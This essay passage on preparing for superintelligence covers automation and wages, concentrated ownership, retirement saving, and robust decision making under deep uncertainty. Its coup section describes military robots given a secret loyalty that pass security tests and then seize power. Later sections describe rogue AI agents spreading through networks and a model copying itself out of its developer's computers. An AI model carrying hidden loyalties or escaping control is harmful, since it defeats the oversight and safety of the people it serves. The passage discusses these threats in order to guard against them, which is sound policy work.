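MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that changes people's preferences, since both will probably come late in the transition. They would still like a few people to become experts in them, because these technologies could affect other problems.

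Some questions can wait only if nobody settles them first. We could sensibly ask a superintelligence how to divide up the galaxies, and a short delay would matter very little given the billions of years available. But the first group able to send out probes could decide the matter for everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sending a one-kilogram probe to each of ten billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. They suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle space beyond the solar system for now.

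The rights of digital minds raise a similar problem. People don't yet know which AI systems, if any, can suffer, and if every copy had a vote, whichever systems copied themselves fastest would hold most power. A superintelligence might help with these questions, but legislators may have to adopt some rules before it exists. MacAskill and Assadi recommend that major laws and treaties on digital rights and space should lapse unless governments renew them. Governments could also agree now on restrictions that would start only when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's, which may be easier to accept while nobody knows who would lose from the restrictions.

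## Seventh check: who shares in the good outcome?

Even an aligned superintelligence could cure every disease and still leave most people poor. Whether most people benefit depends on who commands it, who owns it and who gets the income it produces. These may be different people. For example, a government might command a system owned by a company's shareholders, and might or might not tax the profits and share them out.

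An early agreement between rival countries to share the benefits would help some of the people who could be left out. But people also need a claim on what their own country produces, and most people have had that claim through their work.

### From wages to ownership

Production has always needed both workers and machines. A person with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as owners buy more equipment, each extra piece earns them less and each worker's labor becomes more valuable. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that this is why growing wealth has tended to raise wages, and why owners' share of income in developed countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%.

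If AI and robots can do the work themselves, owners can keep adding machines without needing more workers. The machines stay profitable as their number grows, and a growing share of income goes to the people who own them. Anyone who owns nothing then depends on taxes, transfers or gifts.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, put this into a model. They divide all work into small tasks and rank the tasks by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. As computers improve, machines can do tasks further up the ranking. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output is

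*A* / (*F*²/*K* + (1 − *F*)²/*L*),

where *F* is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers and *A* is a measure of productivity. At the start, *F* is about 0.61, *K* is 4.6, *L* is 1 and *A* is 0.5. The table shows what happens if *F* rises while everything else stays the same.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
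|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

Output rises by nearly a third, but wages fall by almost two-thirds. Wages are lowest when machines can do 82% of the tasks. At that point, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks require, so some have to compete with machines and accept what a machine would earn. If machines can do every task and owners then build ten times as many machines, output rises to 23.5, but the wage stays at 0.5 and workers get about 2% of all income.

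In practice, owners would build more machines while automation was under way, which pushes wages up as long as some tasks still need people. The result depends on which process is faster, and Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

- In business as usual, machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages keep rising.
- In the baseline AGI case, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while growth eventually reaches 18% a year.
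- In the aggressive AGI case, machines can do everything within five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- In the last case, AI takes over a large number of tasks quickly but the rest only slowly. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

Korinek and Suh also consider what could change these results. Shortages of land or minerals hurt workers and can make wages collapse even if automation is slow. AI that speeds up research can make wages rise again after a collapse. Society could also reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of judges and priests, or slow automation down. In the baseline AGI case, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would start holding automation back in about year 14. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost everything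 it could have produced. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek concludes from the differences between these cases that governments need policies they can adapt.

However, nobody in this model becomes poor, because it has a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the machines. When wages collapse, this household gets the money back as an owner, but real households own very different amounts.

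### Who owns the machines?

According to Trammell and Patel's essay, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1%. An average household in the top group therefore owns about 2,700 times as much as one in the bottom half. Poorer families that have any wealth often hold much of it in a house, which contributes nothing to making robots or running data centres. Ownership of private companies is even more concentrated, and these companies' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

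Differences in saving could then widen the gap. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends half of what it earns. After 50 years, the first family is about ten times as rich as the second, and after 100 years about a hundred times. In the past, a glut of capital would have lowered returns and raised wages, helping everyone else catch up. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once machines can fully replace workers.

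Poor countries could also lose their way of catching up. For decades, many have grown quickly by importing equipment and methods that make their workers more productive. If production no longer needs workers, they can no longer grow this way, and a country's income depends mainly on how much capital it already has. Minerals and oil would help a few countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners often own them. A superintelligence that made its home country extremely rich might therefore do little for people elsewhere.

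Trammell and Patel recommend a steep tax on large holdings of capital, preferably a worldwide one. They think redistribution would become easier in one respect, since governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage them to work. But owners could escape the tax more easily. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one country raises its taxes, and the investor puts all new profits in the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. At 100% a year, this would take less than a year.

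Today, large countries can pressure tax havens because the havens have small economies. In an automated world, the country that attracted the most machines might soon outgrow all the others combined, and then nobody could force it to cooperate. This is a reason to negotiate the tax before that happens.

#### Would workers really lose everything?

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may shift income towards owners but doubts that workers' share would fall to zero. It would do so only if people had no advantage at any task, or if capital always earned enough to attract more saving and so kept growing without limit. He thinks owners' share might instead settle at 50%, 60% or 70%.

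One reason is that rapid progress makes equipment obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose about 30% of their value each year. An investor who wants a 5% profit would need a chip to earn about 35% of its price in the first year. If earnings fall below that as chips become more plentiful, investors stop buying more of them.

Albrecht also warns that taxing capital too early would hurt workers. If savers insist on 5% after tax and the government takes half of all returns, an investment has to earn 10% before tax. Savers would then refuse to pay for machines that earned 7%, and the people who would have worked with those machines would be less productive and earn less. Albrecht's warning applies while production still needs workers, and Trammell and Patel's advice is for a time when it doesn't. Governments could satisfy both by agreeing now on a tax that would start only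 once workers' share of income had fallen below a certain level.

A smaller share of income doesn't have to mean lower wages. If total income grows tenfold while workers' share drops from 60% to 10%, their total wages still rise by two-thirds. In a note added to their essay, Trammell and Patel agree that wages might be very high. They worry mainly about inequality. For someone who fears poverty, how much workers can buy matters more than their share of income.

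#### Is inequality the right thing to worry about?

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he would happily let other people own galaxies if he and his family had a thousand times what they have now and didn't age. He also points out that a very small tax could support everyone. If total income grew a hundredfold and the population stayed the same, a 1% tax, shared equally, would give each person today's average income. This is a strong point for the optimists, because sharing the abundance would cost very little.

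But someone still has to collect the tax. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to end up with most of the capital if the law lets them own it, because they would invest better than people. He also thinks it rash to assume that anyone will respect today's property rights after superintelligence arrives. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares such rights to an index card, marked "I OWN YOU" in crayon, that someone waves at the sea.

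These objections make Trammell and Patel's detailed forecasts doubtful, but they don't support the dilemma argument. If ownership protects nobody, people's shares of the good outcome will depend even more on who controls the government and the AI systems.

### Who gives the orders?

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if the economy no longer needed workers. They suggest that power can come from the ability to cause destruction as well as from being needed for production, and that society could find a safe way to keep some destructive power widely spread. A commenter on their essay replies that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state run by machines. The commenter adds that if ordinary people did have this leverage, governments would have a reason to want fewer ordinary people.

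Someone could also use AI to take power before democracy had slowly weakened. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. They think the likeliest people to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. AI could help them in three ways:

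- Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The leaders of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once an army had put them into service.
- A few insiders could have sole access to AI that is superhuman at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking, and use it to build up their power.

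In the past, plotters have needed many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or warn others. Suppose each person involved in a coup has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 200 people then has only about a 2% chance of staying secret, while one that needs five has about a 90% chance. This is why replacing human staff with obedient machines could make coups much easier.

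None of this requires a misaligned AI. Better alignment could even make a coup easier, because a plotter needs machines that reliably follow orders. We therefore can't rely on alignment research alone to prevent one.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to make and enforce rules against such misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to their most advanced models with several independent groups. They want governments to supervise leading AI projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers helps if a coup would require control of all their systems. But if one supplier's robots could take over alone, adding suppliers would create more opportunities for a coup, so governments would also need to limit what each supplier's systems could do.

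In another paper listed by Forethought, Stefan Torges notes that legislatures can barely see how military and intelligence agencies use AI. He proposes laws on government use of AI, more oversight of each branch by the others, and special rules of behaviour for models used by the state.

The case for taking AI-enabled coups seriously rests on reasoning about what future systems could do, and armies may be slow to give machines full control of their weapons. But legislators can pass these safeguards fairly easily now, while governments still depend on people who can refuse unlawful orders. After a successful coup, its leaders would have no reason to pass them.

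### Anthropic's share structure

An AI company's rules may also affect who controls a superintelligence and who profits from it. Anthropic had to describe its rules in detail when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how those rules separate votes from profits.

A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, but no right to profits. The public can buy shares that do earn profits, but all such shares together have only 49.9% of the vote. According to the filing, these shareholders generally won't be able to affect the result of any vote. The founders' share disappears if the number of co-founders in their company stays below three for 90 days.

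A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and the founders hold a majority of the shareholder vote. These numbers come from the company's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot. Existing trustees appoint new ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the founders will largely run the company for as long as they want, and that they can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

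Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. According to the filing, each has about 240 million shares, which together come to roughly 10% of the company. If the founders keep their pledges, they will own about 2% between them and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Giving away the shares would therefore spread Anthropic's profits more widely without spreading control.

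Anthropic has also set aside about 5% of its shares for a fund meant to benefit the public. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If each rise is measured from the last, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions, bringing the total to 15%. The fund might make large donations or pay particular groups directly, and Anthropic mentions workers who lose out because of AI. According to the announcement, as quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), the fund, the founders' pledges and a scheme for employees' donations will together devote roughly 20% of the company's shares to the public good.

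This is a substantial commitment, and few people would prefer that the founders kept the money. But people who hope to benefit from a donation have no right to demand it and no vote on who gets it. Anthropic owns the fund and will decide how to use it. The board also decides whether to add more shares, so later additions are less certain than the first 5%.

If Anthropic built the first superintelligence, these rules could determine who told it what to do. A government could still override them by regulating the company or taking it over, which could be better or worse depending on the government. Lawyers and investors were settling the details in 2026. Shareholders who can't win a vote today will probably find it no easier to change the rules once the company is far more powerful.

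### Is it still worth saving for retirement?

Ownership is the part of this problem that individuals can change, by saving and investing. But Elon Musk told podcast listeners in January 2026 not to "worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Musk expects AI and robots to produce so much that everyone will have enough income to buy whatever they want. In July, he predicted that money would stop mattering by 2036.

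The investor Vinod Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance". *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Khosla believes AI could also make a small elite rich while everyone else faces insecurity, and that he favours a basic income to prevent this. Musk and Khosla both have a lot of money in AI, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what it will produce. Khosla's condition is still right, because producing enough for everyone doesn't ensure that everyone gets it.

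The economist Allison Schrager, in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, is also optimistic about AI but thinks people still need to save. She doubts that even AI can suspend the basic laws of economics. She has backed her optimism by owning shares in an index fund, which holds small stakes in many companies. If AI makes those companies far more profitable, she will benefit because she saved, but someone who took Musk's advice not to save won't.

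#### What saving does to interest rates

Musk's reasoning has some support in economics. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that people should save less if they expect either of the two outcomes in the dilemma. If you expect to be much richer in the future, an extra dollar will be worth less to you then than it is now. If you expect to be dead, it will be worth nothing. Either way, fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so interest rates rise.

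A standard formula, known as the Ramsey rule, shows how large the effect could be. In a version that allows for extinction, the interest rate after inflation is

*r* = *i* + *ηg* + *m*,

where *i* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate they expect, *η* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to them, and *m* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *i* at 1%, *η* at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 30%, which is Chow and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI, it rises to 31%. If they instead expect normal growth and a 10% yearly chance of extinction, it rises to 13%.

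Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the link between growth and interest rates with data on inflation-linked bonds in four countries and economic forecasts for 89. In the forum post that became the paper, they noted that 30- to 50-year interest rates were low in early 2023. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or financial markets were badly wrong about it.

But people don't all expect to get richer at the same rate. A worker who owns no shares and fears that AI will take her job may expect to be poorer even if the economy grows by 30% a year, so she has a reason to save more. Caleb Maresca models something similar in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), where households that expect AI to replace labour may race to build up wealth before it arrives, and interest rates can rise even though people are saving more.

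Maresca's later work casts more doubt on using interest rates to predict AI. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), he models an economy in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% but the return on safe investments falls to nearly zero. The extra return on shares over safe investments rises from 6% to more than 20%. If he is right, rapid growth would benefit shareholders a great deal but people with savings accounts very little.

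The evidence that people save less because of AI consists of individual stories, such as those of Soares and the alignment researchers who took only the minimum pension. In a Federal Reserve survey, 55% of American adults said they had enough set aside to cover three months' expenses, down from 59% in 2021. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes people's difficulty saving partly to inflation and weak wage growth. If many people did stop saving because they expected utopia or doom, Chow and colleagues' argument implies that interest rates would rise, so everyone else would earn more on their savings.

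#### An example with four futures

To decide whether to save, you also need to consider the futures the dilemma leaves out, in which you are alive and still need money. Suppose spending a certain sum now is worth 1 to you. The table gives invented probabilities for four futures and the value to you of having saved that sum in each.

| Future | Probability | Value of having saved | Probability × value |
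|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Shared abundance | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Unequal growth | 30% | 6 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary growth | 40% | 3 | 1.2 |

Saving has an expected value of 3 and a cost of 1, even with a 30% chance that it will be useless. This is a reason to save some of your money but not all of it, because each extra dollar you save costs you more and helps you less than the one before.

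You would need to be at least about 77% confident in the dilemma, meaning that either catastrophe or shared abundance will happen, before saving stopped being worthwhile. In the table, the two futures in which savings are useful have a total probability of 70%, and saving is worth about 4.3 on average if one of them happens. If the ratio between their probabilities stays the same, saving is worth more than its cost until their total probability falls below 1 / 4.3, or about 23%.

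Some people are that sure. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% and of shared abundance at 30% has only 20% left for the other two futures, and by these figures they would be slightly better off spending the money. But a 50% chance of doom isn't enough on its own to favor spending, because with shared abundance at 25% and the other two futures at 25%, saving would still be narrowly worth it.

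The result also depends on what you own. If your savings are in cash or an ordinary house, they might be worth only 2 in the unequal future instead of 6. Saving would then have an expected value of 1.8 and would stop being worthwhile if the combined probability of the two useful futures fell below 39%. Mowshowitz's doubts about property rights have a similar effect. If there is an even chance that someone takes your investments in the unequal future, their expected value in that future falls to 3, and the threshold is 33%.

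But savings could be worth far more than 6 to someone who would otherwise have no income. If they were worth 20 in the unequal future, the expected value would be 7.2, and saving would be worthwhile if the two useful futures together had more than about a 10% chance. This might apply to someone with no family wealth in a country with weak public support for people without work. They may also find it hardest to save, because they need the money now. If giving it up costs them 2 instead of 1, the threshold doubles to about 20%.

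Finally, the table assumes you can't use the money until you retire. If AI takes your job during the transition, savings you can reach immediately could pay your rent for a year, while a pension stays locked until your sixties. Someone who expects a short career and an uncertain future may therefore want to put less into a pension and more into investments they can sell at any time, provided they don't give up too much in tax relief or employer contributions.

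## Choosing preparations when the probabilities are unknown

A saver can guess the probabilities of four futures, check how far those guesses would have to change to alter the decision, and act on the result. Governments have a harder problem because they have to divide money and attention among alignment research, vaccine factories, treaties and laws on who may control AI, and they can't wait for their advisers to agree about what is coming. Some advisers expect superintelligence within a few years and think it will probably kill everyone, while others expect AI to spread slowly through the economy for decades.

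### Deep uncertainty

Someone who bets on a fair die doesn't know which number will come up but does know the odds. Under deep uncertainty, people don't know or can't agree on the probabilities, how actions lead to results, or how to value the outcomes.

Superintelligence involves all three difficulties. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will have transformative effects. According to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*, his 80% range runs from three years to 100. Researchers also disagree about the model, such as whether a shortage of computing power would slow a self-improving AI. And they disagree about values, such as whether a comfortable life without any influence over the future would count as a catastrophe.

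There may also be outcomes that nobody has thought of. Philosophers and economists call this unawareness (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022, *Tough enough?*). Listing possible futures can reduce it, but nobody can prove that the list is complete.

One response is to make our best estimate of the probabilities and choose the policy with the highest expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss the philosopher John Broome, who recommends this for climate change even though he accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities. But a policy that looks best on one estimate may be disastrous on others that fit the evidence equally well. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How to think about an uncertain future* argues that expected-value calculations work well for comparing health charities with good evidence behind them, but are often the wrong tool for setting long-term priorities.

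*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) uses a case from American insurance to show that a single assumption can decide the answer. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress responded with a law that promised to compensate insurers for losses from very large attacks. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that without the law, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack.

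Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tested thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay. The two agencies had assumed that this share was zero, and with almost any other share they would have reached the opposite conclusion. Congress renewed the law.

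Forecasts about superintelligence contain many assumptions like this. Two people who both expect it in 2032 and put p(doom) at 30% would still disagree about whether to build vaccine factories if one expected a takeoff of two weeks and the other a takeoff of five years.

### Testing plans instead of predicting

RAND researchers developed robust decision making around the turn of the millennium for problems of this kind. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), proposed that planners stop asking what the long-term future will bring and ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests across many possible futures. The method has four steps:

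1. List the goals, the options and the things that are uncertain.
2. Use a computer model to work out how each option performs in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. Find out what the futures in which an option fails have in common.
4. Revise the option to fix its weaknesses, compare what the changes cost with what they achieve, and test it again.

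A robust option does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Planners don't have to agree on which future is most likely, because they use the model to find out what follows from each set of assumptions.

Analysts often compare options by their regret, which is the gap between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice would have yielded there. Suppose the best possible plan would score 20 in a severe drought and yours scores 18. Your result is poor, but your regret is only 2 because no plan would have done much better. One common rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest.

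This rule can favour doing more. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to climate policy across 100 model structures, and the most robust policy cuts emissions faster.

#### Water in Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005, it drew up a 25-year plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and recycled water by 600%. The plan didn't account for climate change, so in 2007 RAND helped the agency test it.

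Lempert and colleagues describe how the researchers tested the plan in 200 cases, with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water, water-saving technology and the agency's ability to meet its own targets. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. Nobody knew how likely each case was, so this doesn't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

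The researchers then looked for what the failures had in common. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered in combination: a drop of at least 10% in rainfall, a drop of at least 3% in the amount of rain soaking into the region's aquifers, and a larger than expected reduction in imports because of climate change. If only one or two of these happened, the plan would probably cope. The agency therefore knew which conditions threatened its plan, although it couldn't predict the weather in 2030.

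### Plans with warning signs

The most effective change was to make the plan adaptive. An adaptive plan states what to do now, which trends to watch, and what to do if one crosses a threshold set in advance. Under this version, the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap became too large.

Its immediate investments stayed the same, but the number of failures fell from about 120 to about 30. The agency also chose to expand recycling and store more surplus water from wet years, which reduced the number to 25. Adopting every improvement the researchers considered would have removed nearly all the remaining failures, but it would have been harder to carry out.

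Even some local people who doubted climate change supported the plan, because they only had to agree on what the agency should do if water became scarce. This may be the most useful lesson for AI policy. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2070 may never agree on a date, but they could agree on what the government should do if AI agents start completing most of a laboratory's research without help.

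Larger agencies have used the method too. *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning* describes how the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California tested its 2010 plan in many thousands of cases to help decide which trends to watch.

A warning sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. If Congress waited for the first automated coder before passing the SAFE AI Act, the bill's 18-month delay means most of it would take effect too late for a fast transition. Governments could act on an earlier sign, or do the slow work of hiring staff and writing the rules beforehand. They would also need to check for warning signs far more often than every five years.

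Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each already defined capability thresholds at which they must add safeguards or hold a model back. But each company's thresholds govern only its own conduct, and Mengesha lists emergencies that they don't clearly cover. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's computers but fail to improve itself any further. It would be unclear how dangerous the model was, and the company, the cloud providers and the government might all be discussing what to do for the first time.

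Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of such scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of power and water systems, and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between plans. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they didn't act when their plan required it. Mengesha expects companies to resist these commitments because they prefer to keep their options open.

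Setting the thresholds is hard, because false alarms damage trust and missed warnings let harm build up. Suppose a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 50. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is above 2%, so a warning sign that is right one time in ten is well worth acting on. But such a sign has a 35% chance of being wrong ten times in a row, and few governments would act on it again after that.

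### First uses in AI policy

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) applies robust decision making to four kinds of crisis: a dangerous concentration of power, loss of control over AI, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. It fixes three dimensions in advance, including whether the harm is intended, and gives each two settings. It covers every combination to avoid picking only convenient scenarios, which makes eight scenarios for each kind of crisis, or 32 in all. It then assesses the same list of government capabilities in every scenario.

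The paper describes five rules for deciding which capabilities to build:

- Build what is useful in every future and never backfires.
- Count a capability only if it changes how the crisis ends.
- Exclude any capability whose use would endanger other people.
- Keep anything for which there is no substitute.
- Buy insurance against the very worst case.

These rules can conflict. The power to switch off every large data centre in a country might be very effective against an AI that had escaped control. But shutting down data centres could cut off hospitals, and a president planning a coup could use the same power against rivals. People can use the scenarios to find such conflicts, but they still have to decide which risk they would rather take.

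RAND has also used role-playing exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. They first faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer networks.

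Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also wanted secure communications, backup systems for essential services, and a response plan written before the crisis. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI agents had spread so widely.

Four short exercises can't show which of these measures would work, but most of the measures would also help against human hackers, so governments have reason to fund them even if they don't believe in rogue AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly lists investments that make sense whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different technology. It recommends that governments acquire deep technical expertise, learn to evaluate AI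 systems, track trends in what AI can do, and maintain forums for international coordination.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a national strategy along these lines in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and on keeping its long-term options open, rather than trying to win a race to AGI or restrict the pace of progress. This seems sensible if the main danger is a war between countries with advanced AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares would say that it fails in the future they think most likely, in which someone builds a superintelligence that nobody can correct. Whether a strategy counts as robust therefore depends on whether that future is one of those it is tested against.

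Economic policy may be an easier place to start. Brookings reports that Anthropic organised its economic policy proposals around scenarios for AI's impact. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) calls for preparing institutions before the disruption comes. If unemployment rises only slightly, a government may only need to improve retraining, but if wages collapse, most people would need a new source of income. Governments could prepare both policies now and use employment figures to choose between them.

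Most of this work uses scenarios that people wrote by hand. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a LessWrong post from 2026, recommends generating thousands of them by computer, but its author had not yet seen anyone do this for AI governance. One obstacle is the lack of a tested model. Water planners can check their models against decades of rainfall records, but nobody has a comparable model of how companies, governments and a superintelligence would affect one another. Without one, the generated scenarios might all share the same mistaken assumption.

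### A table of regrets

Planners can still learn something by scoring their options in a few possible futures. The scores in the table below are invented for illustration. Each one shows how much good an option does in a given future. "Institutions" covers laws, treaties, public health, income support and other preparations besides alignment research.

| Option | Only two outcomes are possible | Slow, contested transition | Superintelligence is decades away | Largest regret |
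|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 10 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Split effort | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Institutions only | 2 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the first future, the dilemma is right that only two outcomes are possible, and nearly everything depends on alignment. In the second, companies and countries struggle over AI for years. In the third, much of today's alignment research may be out of date by the time anyone needs it, but better institutions will have been useful the whole time.

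The best scores in the three columns are 10, 9 and 8. Splitting the effort falls short of them by 2, 1 and 2, so its largest regret is 2. Working only on alignment falls short by 0, 5 and 6, and working only on institutions by 8, 0 and 0, so their largest regrets are 6 and 8. Splitting the effort is therefore the best choice under minimax regret, even though it doesn't have the best score in any column.

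Someone who trusts their probabilities can use expected value instead. Alignment only beats split effort by 2 in the first future and loses by 4 in each of the others. If *p* is the probability of the first future, alignment only is better when

2*p* > 4(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* is more than two-thirds. Institutions only can't beat split effort unless *p* is below a quarter. Two people who put *p* at 30% and 60% disagree a great deal about the future, but both should choose to split the effort.

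A fatalist would object to the first column, since they think preparation achieves nothing when only two outcomes are possible. If we set every score in that column to 0, the "institutions only" option has no regret in any future, while doing nothing still has a regret of 9. So even if the fatalist is right about the first future, they should prepare for the other two unless they are nearly certain that neither will happen.

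The result depends on the assumption that half the alignment effort achieves 8 of the 10 units in the first future. If it achieved only 5, splitting the effort would still have a slightly smaller maximum regret than alignment only, at 5 against 6. But alignment only would now have the highest expected value whenever *p* was above 4/9, or about 44%. The table also leaves out how our choices affect which future we get, although a treaty could make a slow transition more likely.

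### Can robust methods be trusted?

The result can depend on which futures the table includes. Suppose we add a fourth, a takeoff so fast that only a full alignment effort succeeds. There, "alignment only" scores 10, "split effort" 3 and "institutions only" 0. The largest regret from splitting the effort rises to 7, and "alignment only" wins with a largest regret of 6. Minimax regret doesn't depend on how likely the new future is, so anyone who dislikes a result may be able to reverse it by adding an extreme case.

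A partial remedy is to ask how likely the new future, the very fast takeoff, would have to be before it should change our minds. If the original first future has half of the remaining probability, the alignment-only option has the higher expected value when the chance of the very fast takeoff is above one in eight. Debating whether the chance is that high is easier than agreeing on an exact figure. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* offers another partial remedy, which is to fix the dimensions of the scenarios in advance. This makes bias easier to see but doesn't remove it.

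Mogensen and Thorstad raise a deeper problem with robust satisficing, the rule by which planners often choose the option that does well enough in the largest number of futures. Counting futures seems to treat them all as equally likely. If we divide the slow transition into nine versions, with rival companies in one, rival states in another and so on, the "institutions only" option does well in ten futures out of 11, though we have changed only how we describe the possibilities. The method is supposed to avoid relying on probabilities, but here it seems to rely on them implicitly.

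Mogensen and Thorstad consider a defence that uses probability estimates instead of futures. If the evidence is too poor to support any exact figure, even a perfectly rational person would keep a range of estimates in mind, and none of them would be the correct one. Preferring an option that does well on most of these estimates is then a bit like following a committee's majority, which doesn't require a probability that each member is right. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure that this will persuade people. They also find the objection harder to answer when planners count futures directly, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

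Regret has a different weakness, which is that an option nobody chooses can change which of the others wins. Suppose a minister proposes a crash programme that puts every available scientist to work on alignment. It scores 16 in the first of the table's three futures and 0 in the other two. The largest regrets are now:

- Crash programme: 9
- Alignment only: 6
- Split effort: 8
- Institutions only: 14

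Splitting the effort was best before the minister spoke, but now working only on alignment is best, even though we have rejected the crash programme and learned nothing new about the other options. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which a third candidate with no chance of winning takes votes from the favourite.

They therefore prefer a fixed standard of what is good enough. The water agency, for example, defined failure as a cost at least 20% above the original estimate. If we count a score of at least 5 as good enough, splitting the effort passes in all three futures, with or without the crash programme. But someone has to choose the standard. If we require at least 9, splitting the effort never passes, while alignment only and institutions only each pass in one future.

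A fixed standard is also better suited to catastrophes. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that runaway warming that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if we discovered that nobody could have prevented it. Likewise, in a future where superintelligence kills everyone whatever we do, every option has a regret of zero. That future therefore shouldn't affect our choice, but it would be absurd to conclude from the zero regret that things had gone well.

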